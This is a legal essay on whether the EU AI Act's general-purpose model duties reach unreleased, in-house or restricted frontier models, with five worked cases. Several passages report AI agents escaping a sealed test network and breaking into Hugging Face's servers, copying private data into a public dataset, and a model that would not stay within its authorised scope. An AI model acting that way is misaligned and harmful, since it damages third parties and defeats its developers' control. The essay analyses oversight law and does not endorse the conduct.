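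The developer might reply that the exclusion covers the whole activity, and that having to evaluate A would slow the development of B. That reading would also put a commercial chatbot outside the Act whenever a customer used it to debug a training script for an unreleased model, which nobody seems to believe.

Work on a model is harder to separate from work the model does for the company when the model takes part in its own training. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the model's parameters accordingly. This is still work on the model, even if the model writes a lot of code, because the developer has no use for the code after scoring it. If the company merges the code into a product, the model is doing work for the company, even if engineers also record how well it did.

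Pistillo doesn't regard Article 2(8) as an exception to the Act's scope, because it stops applying when a model is placed on the market, which is when Article 2(1)(a) starts to apply. If this is right, Article 2(8) adds little to the argument about a model in daily internal use. Article 2(1)(a) doesn't reach the developer of a model that nobody has placed on the market, with or without Article 2(8). Nor can Article 2(8) defeat the integration argument, because if a court accepts that an in-house system places the model on the market, the period that Article 2(8) covers is over. It matters mainly for what happens before the model is placed on the market.

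### From planning to staff trials

Pistillo describes a typical development cycle with three stages: experimentation and planning, pre-training, and post-training. He leaves open whether Article 2(8) covers all of them or only some, and his only example of work excluded from the Act is experimentation and planning. The word "any" in Article 2(8) supports reading it to cover all three. The paragraph makes no distinction based on how expensive the work is or how dangerous the model is.

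During planning, a developer compares architectures, training algorithms and datasets. This is the clearest case for the Article 2(8) exemption, since the model doesn't exist yet. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on a very large amount of data, which gives it most of its general abilities. This is plainly development, so the exemption covers it too, even though the resulting parameters may be worth stealing before anyone has used them.

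Post-training includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and safety training. It remains development even if the developer gives the model tools and lets it act for hours in a training environment. By this stage, however, the developer has a model that can do useful work, and its staff will want to use it.

Staff trials can be testing, use or both. Suppose a company finishes trying a new coding agent on old bugs, then gives it to 500 engineers for their normal work and asks them to report problems. Asking for reports suggests a test, but the company would probably keep the agent running even if nobody filed one, which suggests use. A regulator could check whether the trial had an end date and something to measure, whether code written by the agent went into production, and whether access had spread beyond the team building the model.

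The exclusion most plausibly ends when the company starts to keep the agent's work and rely on it. That is when the developer supplies the system "for first use" under Article 3(11). Evaluating the agent again later doesn't restore the exclusion, which covers only activity before the system enters service.

A developer that replaces its agent every few weeks could argue that each new snapshot is a new system with its own test period. This argument might work for systems, at least if the snapshots differ substantially. It is weaker for the underlying model, because the Commission treats successive stages of development as one model.

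### Tests that reach the live internet

Article 3(57) defines testing in real-world conditions as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. The tester must aim to gather reliable data and check that the system complies with the Act. If a test meets all the conditions in Article 57 or Article 60, it doesn't count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service.

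The drafters seem to have pictured real-world testing as something like a hospital trial. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on a health-management site, describes such tests as involving human participants and prior approval by the authorities. It also warns that the boundary between laboratory development and real-world testing is often blurred. Article 57 covers regulatory sandboxes, which are test schemes supervised by an authority. Article 60 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers tests outside a sandbox, but only for high-risk AI systems.

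Suppose a developer measures an unreleased model's hacking skills on a sealed network, and the model gets onto the internet and breaks into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. The definition refers to systems, but a model with tools and a test program around it is very probably a system. The bigger problems are that breaking into a stranger's servers isn't the system's intended purpose, and that the developer is measuring capabilities, not checking compliance with the Act. The developer has also chosen a simulated environment.

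However, a court could look at where the test actually took place, regardless of what the developer had planned. The limit is presumably meant to protect people outside the laboratory, and an escaped model can harm them even if no one meant it to escape. Still, the rest of the definition fits an accident poorly.

The definition fits a planned test on the live web much better. A developer might let a browsing agent make real restaurant bookings for two weeks before launch. The test is temporary, takes place in real conditions and uses the agent for its intended purpose. If the developer also wants to check that the agent complies with the Act's transparency rules, for example, the exclusion in Article 2(8) probably doesn't cover the test.

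Losing the Article 2(8) exclusion doesn't bring a model under Chapter V, because Article 2(1) still requires the developer to have placed the model on the market. Article 60 applies to a booking agent or a hacking test only if the system is high-risk, and Chapter V contains no rules on real-world tests of models.

The Commission could try a more ambitious argument based on the last part of Article 3(57), under which a test that meets the conditions doesn't count as putting the system into service. It might follow that a test that fails them does count. Outside a sandbox, a booking agent can't meet the conditions, because it isn't high-risk and Article 60 covers only high-risk systems. On this argument, every live test of the agent outside a sandbox would put the system into service and, under Recital 97, place the model on the market.

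But a test that fails the conditions only loses the guarantee that it won't count as putting the system into service. It counts only if the developer has also supplied the system for first use under Article 3(11). A trial in which the agent handles real bookings for months might meet that definition. A two-day experiment probably wouldn't, and an escape from a sealed network is even less likely to. For such an accident, the sentence in Article 2(8) about other EU law may matter more, since data protection law, for instance, doesn't depend on whether anyone has released the model.

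### Models "used for research" before release

A developer could rely more on the exception in Article 3(63), which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission quotes this exception in its guidelines but does not explain it.

This exception takes the model itself out of the definition of a general-purpose AI model, whereas Article 2(8) only excludes an activity from the Act. If the exception applies, the developer has no general-purpose AI model, so Articles 52, 53 and 55 can't apply. The integration sentence in Recital 97 can't apply either, because it begins with the provider "of a general-purpose AI model". The exception therefore threatens the integration argument in a way that Article 2(8) doesn't.

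The exception's wording also differs from that of Article 2(8), which refers to activity *regarding* a model. A model that is "used for research" could be one that researchers are studying, or one that does research itself. Read literally, the exception would cover an unreleased model that is used continuously to design its successor.

I doubt that the drafters meant this.

"Prototyping" suggests work to build the model or a product based on it. The literal reading would also exempt an in-house research model from Chapter V even if it didn't meet the strict conditions of Article 2(6), which would make those conditions largely redundant. Recital 97 repeats the exception in a narrower form, for models whose "sole purpose" before release is research, development and prototyping, so a model also used to draft contracts or write production code wouldn't qualify.

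For a model that its developer never releases, the word "before" allows two readings.

On one reading, "before" implies a later release. The exception would then cover only a temporary stage and lapse once the developer decides never to release the model. Recital 97 gives this reading some support, because it preserves the duty to comply when a developer places a model on the market after that stage. The drafters evidently saw release as the normal end of the research stage. But a model's legal status would then depend on its developer's plans, which outsiders can't see and the developer can change at any time.

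On the other reading, the exception lasts indefinitely for a model that never reaches the market, because the model is always in the period before release. In ordinary English, saying that an author burned a manuscript before publishing it doesn't imply that the book later came out. This reading is closer to the wording and gives developers more certainty, but it would most benefit the most secretive ones.

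The indefinite reading fits the wording better, but it helps developers less than it seems to, because the exception depends on what they use the model for as well as when. A developer whose staff use the model for everyday work loses the exception, however long the period before release lasts.

If the exception lapses, the model meets the definition of a general-purpose AI model. But Articles 53 and 55 bind only providers, so the Commission would still have to show separately that the developer had placed the model on the market.

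The choice between the readings therefore matters mostly for a model that staff use only for research and development, inside an in-house system. For such a model, the argument is circular. The exception ends when the developer places the model on the market. Under Recital 97, building the model into the system counts as placing it on the market only if the model is a general-purpose AI model, and whether it is one depends on whether the exception still applies. A court would have to resolve this, most likely by asking whether the staff were still developing the model or already relying on it.

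The European Commission's test for recognising a general-purpose model doesn't help much here, because it doesn't consider release. The Commission looks for more than 10^23 floating-point operations of training compute and an ability to generate language, or images or video from text. In a footnote, it explains that it changed the compute figure after its consultation because some of the smaller models it had used as examples came from non-commercial groups that trained them only for research. It considered those models unrepresentative of the ones the Act should cover. This suggests that the Commission wants to leave out academic models, not the in-house models of large companies, but the footnote doesn't interpret the word "before" in Article 2(8).

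### Duties that start during development

The clearest duty before release is to notify the Commission. *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, requires a provider to do this within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities "or it becomes known that it will be met". The reason, according to Recital 112 (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), is that developers plan large training runs and allocate the computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will exceed the threshold.

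The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before they start the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, so the notification can fall due before the model has produced any output. The notification must include the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used to calculate it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use.

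Risk assessment also covers the period before release. Article 55(1)(b) mentions risks that stem from a model's development, and Recital 114 refers to measures along the model's entire lifecycle. The European Commission interprets this to mean continuous assessment, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

The Code of Practice, as Pistillo quotes it, lets signatories proceed with a model's development, sale or use only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must also report how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how they intend to develop it further over the next six months. But the code is voluntary and can't extend the Act's duties to a model that the Act doesn't cover.

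All this is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8). LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a legal news summary, listed the Act's relevance during development as a point of uncertainty. It also reported that the Commission had accepted in a Q&A that the duties on notification, documentation and risk mitigation relate to the development stage.

One way to reconcile the provisions is to read the duties as starting only at release. On this reading, the developer has no duties while it trains the model, but once it places the model on the market, it must be able to account for the earlier work. This works well for documentation, which a company can finish after training, but badly for notification. The words "it becomes known that it will be met" would matter only for models already on the market that were approaching the threshold through further training. The words could mean that, but Recital 112 is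 about the planning of training runs in general.

It makes more sense to apply the notification and risk assessment duties to a developer that *plans* to place its model on the market. Article 54 supports this, because it requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative before placing a model on the Union market. In that article, at least, "provider" must include a company that hasn't yet placed the model. The two duties would then be special rules that take priority over the general exclusion in Article 2(8).

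The best textual objection to applying Chapter V duties before release comes from Article 60, which applies to "providers or prospective providers" of high-risk systems. The drafters had a term for companies that aren't providers yet but didn't use it in Chapter V. A developer could add that Article 2(8) excludes "any" development activity and makes no exception for Articles 52 and 55. These points are reasonable, but accepting them would leave the early-notification rule with very little effect.

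If the duties depend on a planned release, a developer that intends from the start to keep its model in-house doesn't owe them, however large the training run. But under the integration argument, giving staff in Dublin an agent built on the model also counts as placing the model on the market. If a developer has this plan before training starts, it is planning to place the model on the market and would have to notify the Commission, even if it doesn't plan to sell anything. Probably few developers read Article 52 this way.

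### When the developer cancels a release

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in the EU, notifies the Commission at the start of training, and then cancels the launch because its own tests show the model is too dangerous.

If the duties begin only at release, the developer never had any, and its notification was voluntary. If they apply while a release is planned, the developer had them until it cancelled the release. After that, only the developer's internal use of the model in the EU would connect it to the EU market.

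The Act has no procedure for withdrawing a notification because of a cancelled launch. Article 52(2) lets a provider argue that its model doesn't present systemic risks, but it doesn't let the provider cite a decision not to sell the model. The European Commission also doesn't accept planned or existing safety measures as a reason to declassify a model, and a developer might describe keeping the model in-house as such a measure. A model whose launch was cancelled could therefore remain classified as having systemic risk even though nobody had any duties for it.

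This would be unfortunate, since a developer that cancelled a launch because of alarming evaluations could then stop evaluating the model. The Commission might answer that the duties last for the model's whole lifecycle, including its use. But the lifecycle determines how long a provider's duties last, and doesn't make a company a provider if it has never placed the model on the market.

The cancellation matters much less if staff in the EU keep using the model in an in-house system, because the integration argument doesn't depend on any plan to sell. If the duties depend on a planned release, postponing that release doesn't end them. A developer would have some incentive to call a postponement a cancellation, and the Commission would need internal documents to tell the difference.

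The outcome is less certain if the developer should have notified the Commission in October, failed to do so, and cancelled the launch in December. If a company with release plans is already a provider, the developer broke the rule in October, and cancelling the launch doesn't undo that. A court might still hesitate to uphold a fine for a model that never reached the market.

### When two versions are one model

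Many unreleased models are later or altered versions of models that a developer already sells. For these, the Commission can argue much more simply that the duties in Article 55 apply, without the integration argument or a broad reading of "supply".

The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, the main run that builds the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it. Anything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle and doesn't create a new model. The Commission chose this broad approach because developers constantly compress, combine and retrain their models, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

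In the following example, the developer estimates its training run at 4.0 × 10^25 operations and plans from the start to sell the model in the EU.

| Date | What the developer does | Result on the Commission's approach |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | Estimates the compute for the run | Must notify the Commission by 4 October |
| 1 October | Starts the large pre-training run | The model's lifecycle begins |
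| 1 March | Sells version 1 in the EU | The model is on the market, with all the duties in Article 55 |
| 1 June | Gives version 2, from the same run, only to its staff | Still the same model, so the duties cover version 2 |
| 1 September | Gives staff a model from a new pre-training run | A new model, which isn't on the market merely because version 1 is |

Version 2 may be considerably more capable than version 1 after three more months of reinforcement learning. Even if no customer ever sees version 2, the developer must assess its risks and protect it from theft, because it placed the model on the market in March. Article 2(8) exempts only work done before a model is placed on the market, so it doesn't cover work on version 2 after that date.

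It also shouldn't matter where the staff work, because the sale of version 1 provides the connection to the Union. Staff in California who use version 2 are using a model that the Act already covers. The integration argument, by contrast, fails if the developer keeps its agent out of the EU.

The Code of Practice fits this approach. Pistillo quotes a passage that requires companies following the code to describe the model versions they make available "and/or" use, including differences in their risks and safeguards. That description would have to cover a version that only staff use.

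The developer's best objection is in Recital 97, which recognises that developers and others may modify or fine-tune models "into new models". The European Commission quotes this passage, but only when discussing changes by other companies, to which it applies a different rule. Such a company normally becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, because the Commission expects a change of that size to alter the model's capabilities or risks significantly.

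In the example, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A customer that used 2.0 × 10^25 operations to train version 1 further would pass that amount and become the provider of the modified model. If the developer did the same work to produce version 2, the Commission would still treat version 2 as the same model as version 1. The developer could fairly ask why the result depends on who does the training.

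The Commission could reply that the one-third rule is meant to decide who is responsible after a change, and that the original developer is responsible for its own changes anyway. This is a good answer when the developer sells both versions, but a weaker one when version 2 stays in-house, because the developer's responsibility for version 2 is then what is in dispute. Still, the broad approach benefits developers, who would otherwise need new documentation for every update. A developer that relies on this approach for the versions it sells will find it awkward to reject it for one it keeps in-house.

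Withdrawing version 1 from sale in May probably wouldn't exempt version 2 from the Act's duties in June. The developer has already made the model available for the first time, and the Commission counts use as well as market availability as part of a model's lifecycle. By the same logic, if version 1 had been on the market before August 2025, version 2 should also have until August 2027 to comply.

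The model that staff receive in September comes from a new pre-training run, so it has its own lifecycle and needs its own placing on the market. To apply Article 55 to it, the Commission would have to rely on the integration argument or one of the other contested readings, even if the developer used the same data, code and engineers as before.

Some training methods fall between the two cases. If a developer continues pre-training version 1 on a large amount of new data, the result is most naturally a later stage of the same model, because the new run starts from version 1's general capabilities. It is less clear how to treat a new model trained largely on version 1's answers, a technique called distillation. The European Commission mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, but it doesn't explain whether the new model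 belongs to the old lifecycle. The same problem arises if a developer merges the parameters of a model it sells with those of one it has never released.

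## Five unreleased or restricted models tested against the rules

Whether Article 55 applies to an unreleased model depends on facts that outsiders rarely know, such as where a developer's staff work and which pre-training run a model came from. Four real models from 2026 and one invented example show how much difference these facts make.

The results also depend on how a court reads "placing on the market". On the narrow reading, a developer places a model on the market only when it gives someone outside the company, in the Union, the model or access to it. On the broad reading, the developer also does so when it builds the model into a system for its own staff in the Union (Recital 97), or uses it in an internal process that is essential to a product (the Commission's guidelines). On either reading, the Act can cover an unreleased version of a model already on sale, because the Commission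 treats all versions from one large pre-training run as the same model.

Suppose that all five models exceed the compute threshold for systemic risk, which is likely for the real ones.

### The internal model in the Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several new research models that it didn't intend to release, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July, agents running on one of them broke into Hugging Face's systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Only "a small number of OpenAI personnel" used this model, for internal research, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, as quoted by the news site CyberScoop. OpenAI had trained the model for capabilities including persistence and collaboration between agents. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale, also took part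 and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) called the internal model a research prototype and reported deactivating and encrypting it.

Andrš starts from this incident in warning that the Act may cover in-house models. She considers the question especially important for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves entirely autonomously, because this often involves internal deployment. That is a good reason to want an answer, but the Hugging Face model is an awkward test of her thesis because the incident happened while OpenAI was evaluating the model, and Article 2(8) excludes that kind of work.

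The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* takes the narrow view that the duties in Article 55 start when a developer places a model on the market, and that OpenAI never did so with the model that did most of the damage. If the narrow reading is correct, the article is probably right about OpenAI, because nobody outside the company received the model or had permission to use it. The model's agents ran commands on other companies' servers, but they broke in, so there was no agreement to supply anything.

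The Commission official who argued that an escaped model can trigger the Act would therefore need another legal basis. The rule on AI output used in the Union doesn't provide one, because it applies to systems rather than models, and a company whose servers an agent attacks isn't using the agent's output in any ordinary sense.

On the broad reading, the Act covers the model only if OpenAI put a system built on it into service in the Union. The evaluation setup, with its tools and isolated virtual computers, was probably an AI system, but OpenAI was testing it. The meaning of "internal research" matters more. If the staff were only studying the model, it was still in development. If they used it to do research, for example on other models, OpenAI was already relying on it, and one team member using it in Dublin might have been enough to place it on the market.

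The scientific research exemption probably doesn't help OpenAI. The company calls the model a research prototype, but it trained the model to be more persistent and better at teamwork, both useful in a commercial agent. Work to improve capabilities counts as product-oriented under Pistillo's comparison with chemicals law. OpenAI could still try to show that it wanted only to understand these behaviours, and its decision never to release the model would support that claim.

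A simpler argument for coverage may rest on how the internal model was trained. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model that already has its general abilities, so the internal model must have come from an earlier pre-training run. If the same run also produced a model on sale in the EU, the Commission would treat the two as one, and OpenAI would have had the Article 55 duties wherever its staff worked. OpenAI compares the internal model with GPT-5.6 Sol only in scale, which is compatible with a shared run but doesn't establish one. I would first check whether the internal model shared a run with a model on sale in the EU, then whether any of its users worked there.

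OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The difference could be that this one involved GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, it had to report serious incidents involving Sol even when they happened during internal tests, because Article 2(8) excludes only tests before a model is on the market. If the internal model had acted alone, the Commission would have needed one of the contested arguments above to require a report.

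Whether the break-in was a "serious incident" under the Act's definition is also debatable. According to The Next Web, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. That could count as serious harm to property, though the drafters may have meant only physical damage.

EU officials have since spoken about such incidents in general terms. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's tech chief, cited agents that had escaped their environment over the summer and praised the Act as a strong basis for dealing with them. She has also defended the Act by pointing out that its rules cover a model's lifecycle, according to the Arabic news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab48, 2026). That argument works for an unreleased version of a model on sale, but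 for an unreleased model with its own pre-training run, it assumes that the Act covers the model, which is the point in dispute.

In October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies to questions it had sent in late August about their safety and security measures, including what stops a model from taking unsanctioned action. The Commission hadn't named the companies, but Mondaq (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as reported recipients. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. None of this shows that the Commission considers OpenAI's internal model covered, because both companies sell other models and the Commission can ask about those without taking a position on the ones they keep internal.

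### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had far-reaching hacking capabilities. It gave a preview version to a small group of mainly US companies so they could fix weaknesses in their software before a wider launch, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. The think tank CEPS (2026) names Amazon, Apple and Nvidia among the companies with early access under the programme, Project Glasswing.

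Anthropic gave these outside companies access in the course of its business, so the only missing element is supply on the EU market. If the companies had all been in Munich, Anthropic would have placed the model on that market on any reading of the Act.

The evidence suggests that no partner was in the EU, but it isn't conclusive because "mainly US" leaves room for a few others. Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026) reports that Anthropic had discussed its models with the Commission by mid-April, including cybersecurity models that weren't yet available in the EU. The Commission tried for weeks to get access and failed. On 1 July it confirmed that an invitation from Anthropic to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", after a US government export ban (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions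 over Claude Mythos access* (2026)). But this evidence is about public bodies, and a European company could have had access without the Commission mentioning it.

Supplying the preview to a US partner might also have brought it under the Act. Article 3(10) requires supply for use on the Union market, but the recipient doesn't need to have its headquarters in the Union, and companies the size of Amazon have engineers in Europe. If Anthropic's terms allowed those engineers to use the preview in an EU office, the Commission would have a reasonable argument that Anthropic had supplied the model there. Anthropic could reply that a contract between two American companies doesn't put anything on the Union market just because the work includes a team in Dublin. Nobody has tested this point, and I think it could go either way.

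The invitation to ENISA, if it was a firm offer of access, may have placed Mythos on the EU market before the agency sent a single request, because even an offer can count as supply under the Blue Guide. Anthropic's best counterargument is that a security agency examining a dangerous model is not its customer. That would be persuasive if ENISA only wanted to evaluate Mythos, but less so if it planned to use the model to protect its own networks.

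Commission officials spoke as if the Act was already relevant to Mythos. On 17 April, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier noted that Anthropic had committed to the Code of Practice. He told reporters that, under the code, developers must assess and mitigate risks from "a service that may or may not be offered in Europe". According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a blog that relays a Courthouse News report, Regnier also confirmed that the Commission was seeking information about Mythos's systemic risks under the rules for general-purpose models.

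Regnier's remark is the closest any official has come to answering the question for a named model, but it doesn't settle much, because the code is voluntary. His words fit the view that a provider's duties begin while it plans a release, because a company that *may* offer a service in Europe hasn't ruled out releasing it. CEPS describes the Act's reach more cautiously, as covering non-EU developers that place a model on the European market.

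The Commission's conduct was also ambiguous. IAPP quotes Regnier as saying that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos if needed. A supervisor would say this about a model it had authority over. But Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that in late May officials were preparing to fly to San Francisco to ask Anthropic to make Mythos available to the bloc. A Commission spokesperson later welcomed progress on possible access through ENISA, crediting "strong bilateral cooperation" with the company, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The Commission couldn't yet enforce the rules in the spring, so it had to request access whether or not it thought they covered Mythos.

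The exemptions don't help Anthropic much. Its partners used Mythos, so the use wasn't purely internal. Anthropic describes Mythos as a general-purpose frontier model, which rules out scientific research as its sole purpose. Article 2(8) excludes only research, testing and development that take place before a model is placed on the market. The Act means the Union market, so a model with paying customers only in Texas can legally still be at that stage. But a bank that uses Mythos to secure its software isn't researching, testing or developing the model.

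Use by Anthropic's own staff could also link Mythos Preview to the EU market. Pistillo cites the model's system card as part of his evidence that companies deploy models internally. Under the broad reading, Anthropic would place Mythos on the market if staff in an EU office used a coding tool that runs on it, even if every Glasswing partner were in California.

On the narrow reading, Chapter V applied to Mythos Preview only once someone in the Union received the model. On the broad reading, regular use by a staff member there was also enough. Anthropic's access records would show whether and when either happened. A law-firm article on Mondaq presents restricted access as a way for providers to comply with the Act, since guidance on mitigating systemic risk recommends vetted users and staged access. If the restriction excludes the EU altogether, it also keeps the model off the Union market.

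### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had begun selling an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, that same month. The base model of GPT-6.1 Astra, the model as it stands after pre-training, remains in use for further training.

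The result for GPT-6.1 Astra depends mainly on whether it came from the same pre-training run as GPT-6 Astra. If it did, and GPT-6 Astra is on sale in the EU, GPT-6.1 Astra is a later version of a model already on the market. OpenAI then has the Article 55 duties for it even on the narrow reading, which the sale of GPT-6 Astra satisfies.

The version number suggests a shared training run but doesn't prove it. For example, OpenAI presented GPT-4.5, released in 2025, as an advance in pre-training, not just a retrained GPT-4. The AI Office could settle the point by asking OpenAI which run each model came from.

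OpenAI could argue that GPT-6.1 differs enough from GPT-6 to be a new model under Recital 97. If OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 because it behaved much worse than GPT-6, that might support the argument. But the argument would be uncomfortable to make about a model OpenAI considers too unreliable to sell.

If GPT-6.1 came from a new training run, the answer is much less clear, because OpenAI had supplied it to nobody. But OpenAI had planned to release it. If the duties to notify the Commission and assess risks apply while a developer plans an EU release, OpenAI had those duties for GPT-6.1 well before October. "Shelved" could mean postponed or abandoned, and only abandoning the release would plausibly end those duties.

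Further training of the base model is work on a model, so Article 2(8) excludes it as long as nothing from that run is on the market. If OpenAI eventually sells a safer model from the same base, the Commission's lifecycle rule would apply to the whole family from that day, and the exclusion would end even for any copy of GPT-6.1 that OpenAI had kept after shelving the model months earlier.

Neither the internal-use exemption nor the research exemption fits GPT-6.1 well. OpenAI developed it as a product, and cancelling the launch didn't make it a research model. The broad reading makes a difference only if the pre-training run was new and employees in the Union use GPT-6.1 for their work. Using it to write OpenAI's production code would count as such use, but training the base model further would not.

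The Act is more likely to cover this model than the other three real ones, and the Commission may not need Recital 97 to show that it does.

### OpenAI's mathematics model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They came from an unreleased model that was also behind the company's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, which a computer can check step by step, and OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Anyone in the EU can read the manuscripts, although nobody outside the company can query the model.

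An API customer also receives only text, but chooses the questions and has a right to an answer. A reader in Bonn gets only what OpenAI decided to publish, with no rights over the model. Publishing the manuscripts therefore doesn't supply the model, so under the narrow reading the model falls outside the Act.

The manuscripts are a test case for the rule on output used in the Union, which Apollo Research says can bring internal systems under the Act. A mathematician in Bonn who builds on one of the proofs is using that output in the ordinary sense. Recital 22 also seems to require that OpenAI *intended* use in the Union, which is harder to establish because it put the papers online for the whole world. Slaughter and May warn that the boundary between intended EU use and incidental downstream use is uncertain, and that a company may be unable to control an output once it has left the platform.

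A court's decision on where to draw that line would have little effect on how the Act treats the model, because the output rule covers only systems. At most, OpenAI would be the provider or deployer of a mathematical system, with few duties except perhaps marking the text as AI-generated.

A better argument for coverage comes from the Commission's example of internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service. OpenAI couldn't have provided these 722 manuscripts without the model that wrote them. But free research papers may not count as a product or service. If they did, any company that wrote its public blog with an in-house model would have placed that model on the market, and I doubt the Commission intends that. A paid service that sent proofs to engineering firms would be a much stronger case for coverage.

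This is also the only real model here with a serious claim to the scientific research exemption. Proving theorems is science on any definition, and most of the results are unlikely to end up in a product. If OpenAI developed the model specifically for mathematics and uses it for nothing else, Article 2(6) exempts both the model and its output, so the argument based on readers in Bonn would also fail.

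But a company rarely trains a frontier model only to prove theorems. Mathematics is convenient for training and measuring reasoning because a computer can check many of the answers, and better reasoning is valuable in commercial models. If OpenAI developed the model as a step towards its next product, the manuscripts came out of product-oriented research. The exemption also doesn't apply if OpenAI's engineers use the same model to draft code.

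A model trained narrowly enough for mathematics might not be a general-purpose model, in which case Chapter V wouldn't apply to it. That seems unlikely for a model that writes hundreds of papers in readable prose, but the definition depends on the range of tasks a model can do competently, and OpenAI would have the evidence of that range.

Article 2(8) is of limited use to OpenAI. Engineers are testing the model when they check how well it handles a problem, but the company is using the model's work when it publishes the answers as mathematics. OpenAI can say it did both at once, which is probably true, and a regulator would struggle to separate them.

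The broad reading therefore covers the model only if OpenAI's staff in the Union use it in an in-house system and the scientific exemption does not apply. Whether the model is covered would depend largely on what OpenAI uses it for besides mathematics. If the model shared a pre-training run with a model on sale, most of this analysis would be unnecessary. The same is true of the Hugging Face model.

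### A teacher model that only produces training data

Developers sometimes train a large model mainly to teach smaller ones. In April 2025, Meta described Llama 4 Behemoth as the teacher of its released Llama 4 models. But Meta presented Behemoth as a model it wasn't releasing yet, so the following example uses a simpler, invented model.

A developer in California trains a teacher model with 6.0 × 10^25 operations. The developer uses a script to generate a trillion tokens (fragments of words) of worked solutions with this model, then trains a separate, smaller student model partly on this text and sells the student in the EU. No employee uses the teacher for anything else, and nobody in the EU can access it.

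Customers get access only to the student model, so under the narrow reading the rules don't cover the teacher model. Article 3(9) concerns the model that the developer supplies, even if that model's abilities come largely from the teacher.

The integration argument also fails, because even if the script and the teacher together make up an AI system, the developer uses that system in California and hasn't put it into service in the Union. Sending the training data to a Dublin office wouldn't change this, because the data are the system's output.

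The Commission's example of internal processes leads to a different answer. Writing the training data is essential to providing the student, and the developer provides the student to customers in the Union. The example mentions the Union only in connection with people's rights, so a literal reading places the teacher on the EU market even though it has never run there. This is the widest gap between the guidelines and the Act among the five cases. A developer that challenged the Commission would have a good chance of winning, because Articles 3(9) and 3(10) require supply on the Union market, and the teacher has not been supplied there.

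The developer could also rely on the exception in Article 3(63) for models "used for research, development or prototyping". The teacher fits those words well because it is used only for development, which also meets the "sole purpose" condition in Recital 97. The Commission would have to argue that "development" means development of the teacher itself, and that a finished model generating training data is past that stage. That seems the more sensible reading, but the wording also allows the developer's. The scientific exemption would not apply, because the developer made the teacher to improve a product.

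The teacher still affects the duties for the student. Recital 111 includes generating synthetic data in a model's cumulative training compute. A model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes. If the teacher has 300 billion active parameters, the calculation is:

2 × (3 × 10^11 parameters) × (10^12 tokens) = 6 × 10^23 operations

If training the student took 9.6 × 10^24 operations, that alone would put it just below the threshold for systemic risk. Including the operations used to generate the synthetic data would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold. One could also add the 6.0 × 10^25 operations used to train the teacher, since the developer trained it only to improve the student, but the recital mentions generating the data, not training the model that generates it.

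The developer therefore has to evaluate the student and assess risks from the student's development, including any undesirable behavior it may have learned from the teacher. Unless the Commission's example holds, the developer doesn't have to evaluate the teacher or protect its parameters. This is odd because the teacher is more capable and probably more attractive to steal.

If the developer had shrunk the teacher instead of training a separate model on the teacher's answers, the student would come from the teacher's own pre-training run. Under the Commission's approach, the two would then be one model, and selling the student would also place the teacher on the market.

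### The five models side by side

In the table, "shared run" means the model came from the same large pre-training run as another model on sale in the EU. "EU staff use" means employees in the EU use the model for their work through an in-house system.

| | Hugging Face model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra | Mathematics model | Teacher model (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supplied to others?** | No | Yes, but apparently not in the EU | No | No, only its output | No, only its student |
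| **In a system for own use in the Union?** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| **Purely internal use?** | Intended to be | No | Apparently | Doubtful, since OpenAI publishes the results | No, essential to a product |
| **Scientific research only?** | Probably not | No | No | Possibly | No |
| **Still before release?** | Yes, with no release planned | In the EU, apparently yes | Yes, unless shared run | Yes | Yes, with no release planned |
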